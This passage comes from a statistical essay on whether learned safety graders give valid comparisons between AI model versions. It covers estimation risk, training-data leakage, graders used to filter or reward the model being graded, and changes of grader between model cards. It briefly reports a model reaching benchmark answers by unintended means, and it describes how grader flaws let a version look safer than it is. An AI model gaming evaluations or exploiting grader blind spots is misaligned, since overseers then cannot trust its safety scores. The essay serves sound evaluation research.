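$$\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_t\big(f_t(\hat\theta_R) - E[f_t(\theta_0)]\big) \to N(0, \Omega),$$

where $\Omega$ is the long-run variance of the loss at $\theta_0$. The Lasso's coefficients have a complicated, non-normal distribution, but neither that distribution nor the limit of $P/R$ affects the result. The economist can use the Diebold-Mariano standard error as it is.

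### How well the intervals work

Escanciano and Parra checked the theory on simulated data with as many predictors as observations. In two of the three designs, the predictors were independent. In one of those, five coefficients were different from zero at every sample size. In the other, the number grew from 5 to 18 to 50. In the third design, there were 15 non-zero coefficients, and every predictor was the first one plus a little noise. They simulated each case 500 times and recorded how often a nominal 95% interval contained the target:

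| Design | $P/R$ | $T=1{,}000$ | $T=2{,}000$ | $T=6{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five non-zero coefficients | 1 | 75.8% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| | 0.25 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Growing number of non-zero coefficients | 1 | 75.4% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| | 0.25 | 93.0% | 78.4% | 37.4% |
| Nearly identical predictors | 1 | 46.6% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| | 0.25 | 82.4% | 64.2% | 16.8% |

$T$ is the total number of observations, $P + R$. At $T = 1{,}000$ the first two designs are the same, so the small differences between their results are simulation noise.

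The pattern is consistent with the sparsity condition. With an even split and always five non-zero coefficients, $s\log p/\sqrt R$ falls from 1.5 to 1.2 to 0.8 and coverage improves. When the number of non-zero coefficients grows with the sample, it rises from 1.5 to 4.3 to 7.9. More data then makes the intervals worse, because they get narrower around an average loss that is too high. Even when every condition holds, as it does in the five-coefficient design, the theory can need a large sample to be accurate. With an even split and 6,000 observations, the intervals in that design still miss the target 10% of the time.

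These intervals fail only as intervals for $\theta_0$. The simulated observations are independent, so the argument for a frozen grader also applies to the fitted Lasso, and the same intervals should contain its expected loss about 95% of the time in all three designs. An economist who plans to use that fitted model can rely on them, but they can be badly wrong about how well the best linear forecast would do.

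### Choosing the split

Escanciano and Parra recommend using 80% of the data for training and 20% for evaluation, which makes $P/R$ equal to 0.25. This reduces estimation risk because a larger $R$ improves the predictions and a smaller $P$ reduces the factor $\sqrt P$ that multiplies their remaining error. In the design with five non-zero coefficients and 1,000 observations, moving from an even split to 80/20 reduces $\sqrt P\,s\log p/R$ from 1.5 to 0.6.

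Reducing $P$ from 500 evaluation observations to 200 makes the interval about 58% wider. A small $P$ also makes up for a slow rate only up to a point, as the 37.4% in the table shows. In published work, Clark and McCracken found values of $P/R$ from 0.05 to 10, with even splits fairly common, and little theory about which is best.

An even split is better for some hypotheses. Escanciano and Parra also developed a test of whether past data can predict the average size of the next change in an exchange rate. They multiply each change by the model's prediction of it and check whether the products average zero. If the changes are unpredictable, the products average zero whatever the model's coefficients, so the test doesn't need a fast rate. In one simulation with 1,000 observations and a predictable component, the test detected the component 76% of the time with an even split and 60% with an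 80/20 split. The false-alarm rate was close to 5% with either split.

For two of 12 series of real exchange rates, the choice of split changed whether the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The p-value for daily changes in the Hong Kong dollar was 0.04 with an even split and 0.45 with an 80/20 split.

### Neural networks and open cases

Most modern classifiers are not penalised linear models like the Lasso. In a May 2025 revision of their working paper, Escanciano and Parra also verified the conditions for deep neural networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome, provided cross-entropy is both the training and the evaluation loss. The network's depth may grow only with the logarithm of $R$, and the theorem applies to the network that exactly minimises a penalised training loss, which ordinary training may not find.

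The function the network is learning also has to be very smooth. If the true log-odds have smoothness $a$ (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay bounded) and $d$ inputs, the squared prediction error shrinks like $R^{-a/(a+d)}$, ignoring logarithms. With independent data, this is faster than $1/\sqrt R$ only if $a$ is greater than $d$. For ten inputs that means more than ten derivatives, and dependence over time raises the requirement further. Such an assumption would be very hard to justify for a model that takes whole pages of text as input.

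The theorem gives no valid interval for an estimator with a slow rate, and it doesn't cover data whose distribution changes over time or scores that don't average zero. For such scores, Escanciano and Parra expect estimation risk to diverge when there are many parameters, even with a fast rate. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

Corradi (2025), in *Testing Predictive Accuracy with Penalized Regression*, reported problems even under squared error. When forecasts come from the Lasso or similar penalised regressions, the limiting distribution of the Diebold-Mariano statistic may not be centred on zero, even with a fixed number of predictors. If the number of predictors grows, estimation error can also add to the variance, depending on how sparse the model is. These results are compatible with Escanciano and Parra's theorem, which requires a penalty that shrinks quickly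 and a sufficiently sparse model. Corradi found in simulations that normal critical values could be highly misleading, and proposed a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive observations, to reduce the problem.

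## Whether a learned grader meets the two conditions

To apply the theorem to a grader, let the evaluated quantity $f$ be the paired difference and let $h$ be the loss that the grader's developers minimised in training, usually cross-entropy. The limit $\theta_0$ is then the *ideally trained grader*, the one that unlimited labels would produce. It can still make mistakes. Escanciano and Parra wrote about forecasts, and nobody appears to have published an application of their theorem to safety graders, so the derivation below goes beyond their paper.

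### The score of a paired difference

Suppose the grader gives a probability $g_\theta(x, Y)$ that the response $Y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful. The paired difference is

$$f_i(\theta) = g_\theta(x_i, Y_i^B) - g_\theta(x_i, Y_i^A),$$

and its expected derivative at $\theta_0$ is

$$F = E\big[\nabla g_{\theta_0}(x, Y^B)\big] - E\big[\nabla g_{\theta_0}(x, Y^A)\big].$$

So the score of the loss has mean zero only if a small change in the grader's parameters moves the average grades of A's and B's responses by the same amount.

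Training does nothing to bring this about. Take a logistic grader, which computes a list of features $\varphi(x, Y)$ and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is $(g - H)\varphi$, where $H$ is the human label, so at $\theta_0$

$$E_{\text{train}}\big[(g - H)\,\varphi\big] = 0.$$

The gradient of the grade itself is $g(1-g)\varphi$, which gives

$$F = E\big[g^B(1-g^B)\,\varphi^B\big] - E\big[g^A(1-g^A)\,\varphi^A\big].$$

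The training condition balances grades against labels on the training examples. $F$ contains no labels and depends on the responses of two models that the training set may not include.

Cross-entropy has a minimum at $\theta_0$, so a small parameter error in any direction raises it only slightly, but the paired difference has no minimum there. If an estimation error makes the grader stricter about a style that B uses more often, the paired difference rises, and the opposite error lowers it by about as much. The theorem's third assumption therefore also fails, because it requires the expected change in $f$ to be positive and proportional to the squared change in predictions.

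The theorem does fit the question of how well the grader predicts human labels. A developer who reports cross-entropy on held-out labelled responses trains and evaluates the grader with the same loss, so the score has mean zero. But this result is only about the grader, not A and B.

$F$ is certain to be zero in one case, when A's and B's responses have the same distribution. The two expectations are then equal for every $\theta$, and so are the two models' average grades. Estimation error is harmless here, much as it was in Escanciano and Parra's exchange-rate test, where the products averaged zero whatever the coefficients. An evaluator who only wants to know whether B behaves differently from A in any way can therefore use a badly estimated grader without raising her false-alarm rate, provided the grader is independent of the evaluation data. But if the test rejects, she can't conclude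 that the ideally trained grader would also give A and B different average grades.

### A logistic example

Consider a grader with a single feature, which is 1 if the response is written as numbered steps and 0 otherwise. The ideally trained grader has an intercept of −2 and a coefficient of 1, so its grade is 0.119 without the steps and 0.269 with them. A uses numbered steps in 20% of its responses and B in 60%. The grade gap is

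$$(0.6 - 0.2)(0.269 - 0.119) = 0.060.$$

If the developers estimate the coefficient as 1.2, the grade for numbered steps rises to 0.310 and the gap becomes 0.076. The formula for $F$ predicts nearly all of this change in the gap. Its entry for the coefficient is $0.4 \times 0.269 \times 0.731 = 0.079$, and multiplying by the error of 0.2 gives 0.016.

To see whether 0.016 is large, suppose that A's use of numbered steps on a prompt is independent of B's. On 56% of prompts, exactly one of the two responses then has numbered steps, so the paired difference under the ideally trained grader has a variance of $0.150^2 \times (0.56 - 0.4^2) \approx 0.0090$. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is 0.0030, and the shift is about five and a half standard errors. Under the estimated grader the standard error is slightly larger, 0.0038, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.069 to 0.084. This interval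 is valid for the gap under the grader that the evaluator used, but the gap under the ideally trained grader, 0.060, lies well below it.

An error of 0.2 is not unusual. If 40% of the training responses have numbered steps and the labels follow the logistic model exactly, the coefficient's standard error is about $5.35/\sqrt R$, which is 0.2 when $R$ is around 700. Estimating the intercept adds error as well. Putting both into West's formula gives a total variance, scaled by $P$, of

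$$0.0090 + \frac PR \times 0.107.$$

With as many prompts as labels, estimation error adds twelve times as much variance as sampling does, because the grades in the evaluation only take the values 0.119 and 0.269, while the training labels are 0 or 1 and much noisier. For estimation error to add less than 10% to the variance, $R$ has to be at least 119 times $P$, or about 119,000 labels for 1,000 prompts.

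The problem is smaller when the versions are similar. If B used numbered steps in 22% of its responses instead of 60%, the same error in the coefficient would change the gap by only 0.0008, or 0.3 standard errors.

The two versions' responses must be similar, not just their average grades. Suppose the grader uses a second feature, such as a warning at the top of the response, also with a coefficient of 1. No response has both features, A has steps in 20% of its responses and a warning in 60%, and B has the reverse. The grade gap is then exactly zero under the ideally trained grader. But $F$ is 0.079 for the coefficient on steps and −0.079 for the coefficient on warnings. If the developers estimate the coefficient on steps as 1.2 and get the one on warnings right, the gap becomes 0.016. With 1,000 prompts and independent responses, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would be around 5, and the evaluator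 would reject a null hypothesis that is true of the ideally trained grader.

### More labels and fewer prompts

If the score doesn't have mean zero, estimation risk vanishes only if

$$\sqrt P\,F'(\hat\theta_R - \theta_0) \to 0.$$

With a fixed number of parameters, this is West's requirement that $P/R$, the ratio of evaluation prompts to training labels, go to zero. An evaluator who wants to estimate the score gap under an ideally trained grader therefore needs more training labels to go with any extra prompts.

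Published training and evaluation sets vary widely in size. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests each model on 440 unsafe requests and grades whether it complied, using a grader trained on 2,640 human labels. *AILuminate* (2025), from the consortium MLCommons, describes a benchmark whose official version uses 12,000 confidential prompts.

Among general-purpose graders, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) used three quarters of its 13,997 labelled prompt-response pairs for training. The training set for *WildGuard* (2024) has 86,759 items, but 48,783 are prompts with no response, which leaves 37,976 for learning to grade responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a total of over 1.19 million samples, 58.8% of them responses.

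The table compares these numbers. Its coverage columns show how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the ideally trained grader's gap if the grader were the one-feature logistic model above with the same $R$.

| Grader | Labelled responses $R$ | $P/R$, 440 prompts | Coverage in the example | $P/R$, 12,000 prompts | Coverage in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SORRY-Bench grader | 2,640 | 0.17 | 74% | 4.5 | 21% |
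| Llama Guard | about 10,500 | 0.04 | 89% | 1.1 | 39% |
| WildGuard | 37,976 | 0.01 | 93% | 0.32 | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard | about 700,000 | 0.0006 | 95% | 0.017 | 93% |

By this measure, recent graders do much better than early ones. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists training sets of 514,617 samples for NemotronGuard, 1.91 million for PolyGuard and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard, but gives no number for Llama Guard 2 or 3. MLCommons keeps its fine-tuning data secret to stop developers from using its grader to pass the test, so outsiders can't calculate $P/R$ for its benchmark.

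But the raw counts overstate $R$. Xie and colleagues' 2,640 labels cover six responses to each of 440 requests, and some of those responses are to reworded versions of the request. Labels that share a request are correlated, for the same reason that evaluation prompts from one template are. Qwen3Guard's developers translated samples into 15 additional languages, and a translation adds less information than a new example. HaloGuard, a filter for user prompts, has over 1.2 million training records according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). None of them is a response, so its $R$ for grading responses is zero.

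The count is even smaller within a single harm category. Only 96 responses in Llama Guard's dataset are labeled as suicide and self-harm, and about 72 of those would have been in the training portion. By comparison, MLCommons tests 1,000 prompts in each hazard category. A grader can apply what it learned about other harms, but an evaluator who compares versions on self-harm alone may be relying on a grader trained on a few dozen relevant positive examples.

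The coverage columns are also optimistic, because the example has two parameters and Llama Guard has 7 billion. For a score that doesn't average zero, Anatolyev's condition was that $Pk/R$ go to zero, where $k$ is the number of parameters. With 440 prompts and 10,500 labels, $Pk/R$ is about 300 million. Taken literally, the condition would rule out every neural grader, including those that work. The number of parameters doesn't measure how precisely a network has learned something, so a useful rate has to be stated for the grades themselves.

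### Rates for functions

The Lasso had a fast rate because only a few of its true coefficients were nonzero. There is no reason to think that most of the best safety grader's weights are zero. A neural network doesn't even have a unique best set of weights, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the grades. The distance $\hat\theta_R - \theta_0$ therefore has no clear meaning.

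The distance between two graders' outputs does. Let $e(x, Y)$ be the estimated grader's grade minus the ideally trained grader's grade for the same response. Then

$$\Delta(\hat\theta_R) - \Delta(\theta_0) = E[e(x, Y^B)] - E[e(x, Y^A)],$$

and its absolute value is at most $r_A + r_B$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the root-mean-square values of $e$ on each version's responses. Estimation risk vanishes if $\sqrt P\,(r_A + r_B)$ goes to zero.

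This is much stricter than the theorem's fast rate, which requires only that $\sqrt P\,r^2$ go to zero. With 10,000 prompts, the fast rate requires $r$ to be well below 0.1, but without a zero-mean score, $r$ has to be well below 0.01. The bound is pessimistic because errors common to both versions cancel in the subtraction, but a general theorem about networks can't guarantee this cancellation.

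*Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2018) proves the kind of rate needed here. It bounds the squared distance between the fitted function and its target, so it doesn't require unique parameters, and it covers logistic loss. For smooth targets, the rate is the one given earlier for networks. The result was developed for estimating causal effects with estimators built so that first-order errors cancel, which means $r$ only has to shrink faster than $R^{-1/4}$. The average paired difference has no such correction. Even if the target function had as many derivatives as inputs, $r$ would shrink like $R^{-1/4}$ at best, so $P$ would have to be small compared with $\sqrt R$, which is about 840 for Qwen3Guard's 700,000 responses.

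Farrell and colleagues studied plain feedforward networks with a fixed number of continuous inputs, whereas graders are transformers that read text. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier*, Kohler and Krzyżak (2023) study a closer case, a classifier that combines many transformer networks, has far more parameters than training examples, and is trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. They assume that the probability of each label is built up from smooth functions that each depend on a few variables. Under this assumption, the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible one shrinks at least as fast as $R^{-1/6}$, or $R^{-1/3}$ if nearly all labels are close to certain.

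Both rates are slower than $R^{-1/2}$, and the logarithms weaken the bounds further. With 1.19 million examples, the first bound, which limits a probability, is about 270 before multiplying by an unknown constant. It is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that transformers learn slowly. However, according to *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023), no method can improve on the slow rate $R^{-1/3}$ for every problem in one broad class of functions.

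Better results are available when the labels are clear-cut. *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* (2018) gives a fast convergence rate for networks trained with cross-entropy when most examples have a label probability near 0 or 1. Human judgments of harm are probably not that clear-cut. Three annotators labelled each response in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement on harmfulness had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With WildGuard's 37,976 responses, Kohler and Krzyżak's better rate would require 97% of them to have odds of more than 33 to 1 in favor of one label.

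Labels from another model are more predictable, and many graders now learn from them. Qwen3Guard's developers had several larger Qwen models vote on the labels. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) provides the closest theory. It shows that when a "teacher" network supplies the training labels and the student network can represent the teacher exactly, the student's excess error falls exponentially with the number of examples. But the smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and one of its teachers has 235 billion, so it seems unlikely to represent that teacher exactly. If it could, the grader would quickly learn to reproduce the teachers' labels, including the wrong ones.

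Developers make graders by briefly fine-tuning a pre-trained language model, and none of these theorems covers that procedure. Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin (2021), in *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer*, used language tasks to illustrate how the classifiers in their theory differ from those used in practice. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for 500 steps, about one pass through the data. Such a grader doesn't minimise its training loss, and its final weights depend on its initial ones.

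Pre-training clearly reduces the number of labels a grader needs. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a kappa of 0.54 with human labels before fine-tuning and 0.81 after fine-tuning on just 2,640 examples. But this result covers only one training-set size, so it doesn't show the rate at which the grader's error shrinks as labels are added. Kappa also measures agreement with people, while estimation risk depends on how much the gap between the two versions' grades would change if the grader were trained on a different set of labels.

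The rates also apply only to responses like those in the training set. If a version gives some kind of response up to ten times as often as the training set contains it, the average squared error on that version's responses can be ten times as large. If the training set has no such responses, the theorems give no bound. Qwen3Guard's developers took unsafe responses from base models, which have had no safety training, because safety-trained models rarely write any. The harmful responses of a carefully trained version B may look different from those of base models.

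A developer could measure estimation risk without this theory by retraining the grader ten times on resampled labels and grading the same responses from A and B with each copy. If the standard deviation of the average paired difference across the ten copies is a tenth of the ordinary standard error, estimation risk is probably small. This check would miss any error that all ten copies share because $R$ is too small.

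### Yes-or-no grades

Most evaluations turn the grader's probability into a yes or no, so the grade jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and has a derivative of zero everywhere else. In the April 2024 version of their paper, Escanciano and Parra assume that $f$ is twice continuously differentiable, which rules out such a grade. The verdict in *GLiGuard* (2026) also has no useful derivative, because it comes from fixed decision rules that combine separate predictions about the type of harm and the type of jailbreak.

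A zero derivative doesn't mean that estimation error is harmless. Although each grade jumps, the average over many responses usually changes smoothly. If $\tau$ is the threshold and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the densities of the grader's probabilities on the two versions' responses,

$$\frac{d\Delta}{d\tau} = -\big(p_B(\tau) - p_A(\tau)\big).$$

Moving the threshold slightly leaves the grade gap unchanged only if both versions have equally many borderline responses. If 3% of B's responses and 1% of A's have a probability between 0.45 and 0.50, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would raise the gap by 2 points. When the grader has few distinct outputs, the gap can change abruptly. In the one-feature example with a threshold of 0.5, the gap is zero when the coefficient is 1 or 1.2 but jumps to 40 points once the coefficient passes 2.

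Developers also tend to choose thresholds by a criterion other than cross-entropy. MLCommons tunes its graders to miss as few harmful responses as possible and accepts more false alarms. The threshold is then one more estimated parameter that isn't chosen to minimize the training loss.

For yes-or-no grades, the relevant distance between the estimated and the ideally trained grader is the share of responses on which they disagree. Estimation risk vanishes if $\sqrt P$ times this share goes to zero for both versions, so with 2,000 prompts the share has to be well below 2.2%. Most theory on classifiers bounds the excess error rate, which can be far smaller than the share of disagreements. Suppose 55% of annotators would call a response harmful. A grader that passes it is wrong 55% of the time and one that flags it is wrong 45% of the time, so the excess error is only 0.1 even though the grade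 changes from 1 to 0.

The training loss also matters. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) shows that networks trained with hinge loss, which rewards only classifying examples correctly by a margin, reach the best possible rate for yes-or-no decisions, up to logarithmic factors. The same guarantee is not available for networks trained with logistic loss, which use data to learn exact probabilities even though the decision depends only on whether the probability is above one half. Graders built from language models normally use logistic loss, because its general form, cross-entropy, is how language models learn to predict words.

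### Prompted graders

A general model such as GPT-4o has no $R$ in the sense of the theorem. Its developers trained it on vast amounts of text for many purposes, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the examples taught it to recognise a harmful response. There is no sequence of graders with growing $R$ whose limit an evaluator could study. The model may also change before she repeats the test, and Xie and colleagues give the continual updating of proprietary models as one reason for fine-tuning a small open model instead.

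Evaluators do sometimes use labelled data to choose the grading prompt. The WildGuard team tried various prompts for GPT-4 and kept the one that performed best. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a prompt telling the grader to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.79 to 0.75 and raised the Mistral model's from 0.54 to 0.60.

Choosing from a short list is statistically easier than estimating a coefficient. Suppose one prompt grades 83% of responses correctly and another 80%, and exactly one of them is correct on 15%. The evaluator picks the worse prompt about 22% of the time with 100 labelled examples, 4% with 500, and about 0.03% with 2,000. Once she picks the better prompt, she has the same grader she would have chosen with unlimited labels, so this choice adds no estimation risk, whether or not the score has mean zero. If two prompts are equally accurate but give different grade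 gaps, she can't decide between them by collecting more labels.

### The limit that more training data approaches

Even with unlimited training data, the grader would depend on which examples its developers collect. Qwen3Guard's developers started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. When they doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, the grader changed its label for some borderline responses from unsafe to safe. In a correctly specified logistic model, doubling that ratio lowers the intercept by $\log 2$, or 0.69. In the one-feature example, this reduces the grade gap from 0.060 to 0.037, and adding more data with the same mix would not restore it.

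Mistakes in the labels persist in the same way. GPT-4 labelled many of the responses in WildGuard's training set, and in an audit of 500 items its labels for whether a response was harmful matched the annotators' majority vote 82% of the time. A grader trained on a hundred times as many such labels would reproduce GPT-4's judgments more closely, including its mistakes. MLCommons considers grader errors the largest source of error in its benchmark, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of responses.

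So more training data removes estimation risk but not the error of the limiting grader. Lee and colleagues show that the grader must never err for the average grade to be an unbiased estimate of the true rate, whatever that rate is. The estimated difference between two versions can also be correct if the grader's errors cancel, but the theorem has no bearing on whether they do.

| Null hypothesis | Zero-mean score | Fast rate | Verdict on the ordinary test |
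| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero grade gap under this frozen grader | Not needed | Not needed | Valid for any $R$ if the grader is independent of the evaluation data |
| Zero grade gap under the ideally trained grader | Fails in general when the versions' responses differ | Unproven for fine-tuned language models, and not enough without a zero-mean score | Valid only if the grade gap has settled to well within one standard error, which favours large $R$ and small $P$ |
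| Zero harm gap | Fails in general for the same reason | Not enough, because the limiting grader still errs | Valid only if the grader's average errors on A and B are also equal |

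## Graders that are not independent of the versions compared

The argument for ignoring a frozen grader's training requires each grade to be a fixed function of a fresh response, so it fails if the grader was trained on the responses it is grading. A grader can also be linked to the versions being compared, for instance if the developer used it to train B. In that case the test of the grade gap is still valid, but the grade gap may differ greatly from the harm gap.

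### Evaluation responses in the grader's training data

In Anatolyev's example with 16 predictors and 200 training observations, estimation error raised the average squared error on new data by about 8%. Least squares also fits some of the noise in the training observations, which makes the average squared error on them about 8% too low. Scoring one forecaster on the data used to fit its model and a rival on new data would therefore be unfair. An evaluator makes a similar comparison if the grader's developers trained it on A's responses to the evaluation prompts, because the grader then makes fewer mistakes on A's responses than on B's.

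Suppose both versions are harmful on the same 5% of 2,000 prompts. On new responses the grader flags 90% of the harmful ones (its *sensitivity*) and passes 98% of the harmless ones (its *specificity*). But it has memorised the human labels for A's responses, so it makes no mistakes on A. It flags 5.0% of A's responses and

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 6.4\%$$

of B's. Ten prompts count against A only and 38 against B only, so McNemar's $z$ is 4.0, and B looks significantly worse although the harm gap is zero. The direction depends on how common harm is. Above a harmful rate of about 17%, the grader misses more of B's responses than it wrongly flags, and B looks safer than A.

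This leakage will usually involve the older version, A, because B did not exist when the grader's developers collected their labels. SORRY-Bench's grader was trained on labelled responses to the same 440 requests that the benchmark uses, so a model whose responses were among them is graded partly on the grader's training data. Leakage can also occur with a prompted grader if the evaluator includes some of A's responses in the prompt as examples or chooses the wording that best fits the labels on A's responses.

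The evaluator can check the grader without human labels by sampling a second set of responses from A to the same prompts and grading them. Both sets come from the same model, so their flagged rates should differ only by chance. Here the rate would be 5.0% for the old set and 6.4% for the new one. The check can miss a grader that has memorised which prompts lead to harmful responses, because this also helps it grade A's new responses.

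A paired test on fresh prompts removes the effect of memorised labels, and in the example both flagged rates become 6.4%. But if most of the grader's training responses came from A, it may still make fewer mistakes on A because it is familiar with A's general style.

### A version trained with the grader

Developers often use classifiers to filter training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for instance, mentions safety classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data. This filtering affects a later comparison if the same classifier is also the evaluation grader, or if it makes the same mistakes as the grader.

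Take the same grader and let A be harmful 5% of the time, with the same chance of harm on every prompt. The developer samples many responses from A, deletes the ones the grader flags and trains B to reproduce the rest. If the training works perfectly, 10,000 responses from each version break down as follows:

| Response | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, flagged | 450 | 0 |
| Harmful, missed | 50 | 53 |
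| Harmless, flagged | 190 | 0 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,310 | 9,947 |

The flagged rate falls from 6.4% to zero, so the grade gap is −6.4 points. The harmful rate falls from 5% to $0.005/0.936 \approx 0.53\%$, so the harm gap is about −4.5 points. B is much safer than A, but the grade gap overstates the improvement by nearly 2 points because the filter also removed A's false alarms. The grader misses every harmful response that remains, so its sensitivity on B is zero and it performs the same as a grader that passes everything.

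The harm gap depends on the assumption that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that A is always harmful on 5% of prompts and never on the others. The grader still flags 90% of the harmful responses, and B learns to reproduce A's unflagged responses prompt by prompt. A's unflagged responses to the dangerous prompts are all harmful, so B stays harmful on the same 5% of prompts. The harm gap is then zero, while the grade gap is still −6.4 points. Real training would probably produce a harm gap between those of the two cases, since a prompt with few unflagged responses contributes little data and B may learn to refuse it.

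Using the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning is riskier than filtering, because training can lead B to give responses that A never gave. If 6% of B's responses became harmful in ways the grader misses, the grade gap would still be −6.4 points, but the harm gap would be +1 point.

Using fresh prompts does not solve this problem. On 2,000 new prompts, the grader would flag about 128 responses from A and none from B, which gives a $z$ of about 11. The test of the grade gap is valid because the developer fixed B and the grader before drawing the prompts.

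A better check is to regrade both versions with a grader that was not used in training. Suppose this grader has the same sensitivity and specificity as the filter, but its errors are unrelated to the filter's. In the example with equal risk on every prompt, it would flag 6.4% of A's responses and 2.5% of B's, a grade gap of −3.9 points. That is fairly close to the harm gap of −4.5, and the difference comes from the second grader's ordinary errors. But if the second grader misses the same responses as the filter, regrading will reproduce the wrong answer. This may well happen when the two graders are built on the same base model or trained on the same labels.

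*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives some indirect evidence about graders that are related to the models they grade. It studies judges that evaluate "student" models trained on synthetic data. The model that wrote the data is either the judge itself, a model from the same family, or a model connected to the judge by inheritance. The judges were biased towards their related students on several benchmarks, and this bias was harder to detect than previously known biases. The size of the effect may be different when a grader filters the training data or supplies a reward, because these influence a model differently from writing its training data.

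The other check is to have people label a sample of the responses that the grader passed. In the table, 0.53% of each version's passed responses are harmful, so the evaluator would learn that B improved only on the kinds of harm the grader catches. But people would have to read about 1,900 passed responses from each version to find ten harmful ones.

### A new grader for the new version

Suppose a developer graded A with an old grader and now grades B with a new one. Write $\bar G_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar G_{\text{new}}$ for the average grades under each. The difference between the two published figures has two parts:

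$$\bar G_{\text{new}}(B) - \bar G_{\text{old}}(A) = \underbrace{\bar G_{\text{new}}(B) - \bar G_{\text{new}}(A)}_{\text{version effect}} + \underbrace{\bar G_{\text{new}}(A) - \bar G_{\text{old}}(A)}_{\text{grader effect}}.$$

Both parts contain $\bar G_{\text{new}}(A)$, the average score the new grader gives A's stored responses. Without it, nobody can separate the two effects, however many prompts there are.

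OpenAI published all four averages for a change in how it scores HealthBench, a test of health performance and safety on which higher scores are better. Long answers tend to score well, so OpenAI now adjusts for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding 2.99 points for every 500 below.

| Scoring rule | GPT-5.3 Instant (A) | GPT-5.5 Instant (B) | B minus A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
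| Unadjusted | 47.9 | 50.9 | +3.0 |
| Adjusted for length | 49.6 | 51.4 | +1.8 |
| Effect of the new rule | +1.7 | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Subtracting A's old score from B's new one would give an improvement of 3.5 points, almost half of it from the new rule. The rule also reduces the version effect from 3.0 to 1.8 points, because A's answers were shorter and gained more. So there is no single grader effect to subtract from every model's score. OpenAI avoided this problem by recomputing the earlier models' scores.

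In May 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader for single-turn harmful requests, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The old grader tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale, while the new one gives more scores in the middle and so catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless. Anthropic warns that earlier models' scores may therefore differ slightly from those in their own system cards.

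Under the updated evaluation, Opus 4.8 failed on 2.02% of the prompts and its predecessor Opus 4.7 on 2.57%, a version effect of −0.55 points. If the old grader had failed Opus 4.7 on, say, 1.80%, a reader comparing the two cards would have seen a regression of 0.22 points, the sum of the version effect of −0.55 and a grader effect of +0.77.

The grader effect is easy to estimate from stored responses. Both graders judge the same text, so randomness in A's behaviour plays no part, and the evaluator can run McNemar's test on the responses where their verdicts differ. In March 2026 Anthropic re-marked stored results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-research capability. An improved detector found nine more answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them as incorrect without rerunning the benchmark, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, which is purely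 a grader effect. However, Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so comparing its new score with those of the other single-agent configurations would again mix two graders.

Stored responses also preserve A's original behavior. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 card that the comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may vary slightly from published values. Rerunning both versions fairly compares two current models, but A may differ slightly from the model OpenAI first released under that name.

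Regrading isn't enough if the prompts have also changed. For multi-turn tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced both the grader and the model that plays the user, and the new simulated user is more persuasive. A's old conversations contain the old user's messages, so the evaluator has to run A again with the new one. New prompts alone can also change a model's score. In June, Anthropic shifted its violence prompts towards planning and logistics, and the harmless response rate of Opus 4.8 fell from 97.98% to 97.46%. That 0.52-point drop is nearly as large as the model's lead over Opus 4.7.

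The reason a model's score changes between cards is sometimes unclear. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 puts Claude Fable 5 at 98.51% on claude.ai and Opus 5 at 98.54%. In Anthropic's September card, Fable 5 is up to 99.54% and Opus 5 is unchanged. The card attributes such changes to "routine evaluation updates", so a reader can't tell whether the grader, the prompts or something else caused the one-point gap between the two models.

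Google DeepMind's September 2026 model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports updated queries and refinements to the automated evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives. It warns that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

A paired test on fresh prompts fully corrects for a change of grader, provided the new grader judges both versions and the developers finished it before they looked at B's results. Suppose they read B's 128 flagged responses from a run of 2,000 prompts, find 38 false alarms and rewrite the rubric until all 38 pass. If the new wording removes only half of A's false alarms, two equally harmful versions get flagged rates of 4.5% for B and about 5.5% for A, and B looks a percentage point safer. Fresh prompts would show whether the rewritten rubric merely fits those 38 responses, but they would not help if it fits B's style in general.

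### A grader from the same family

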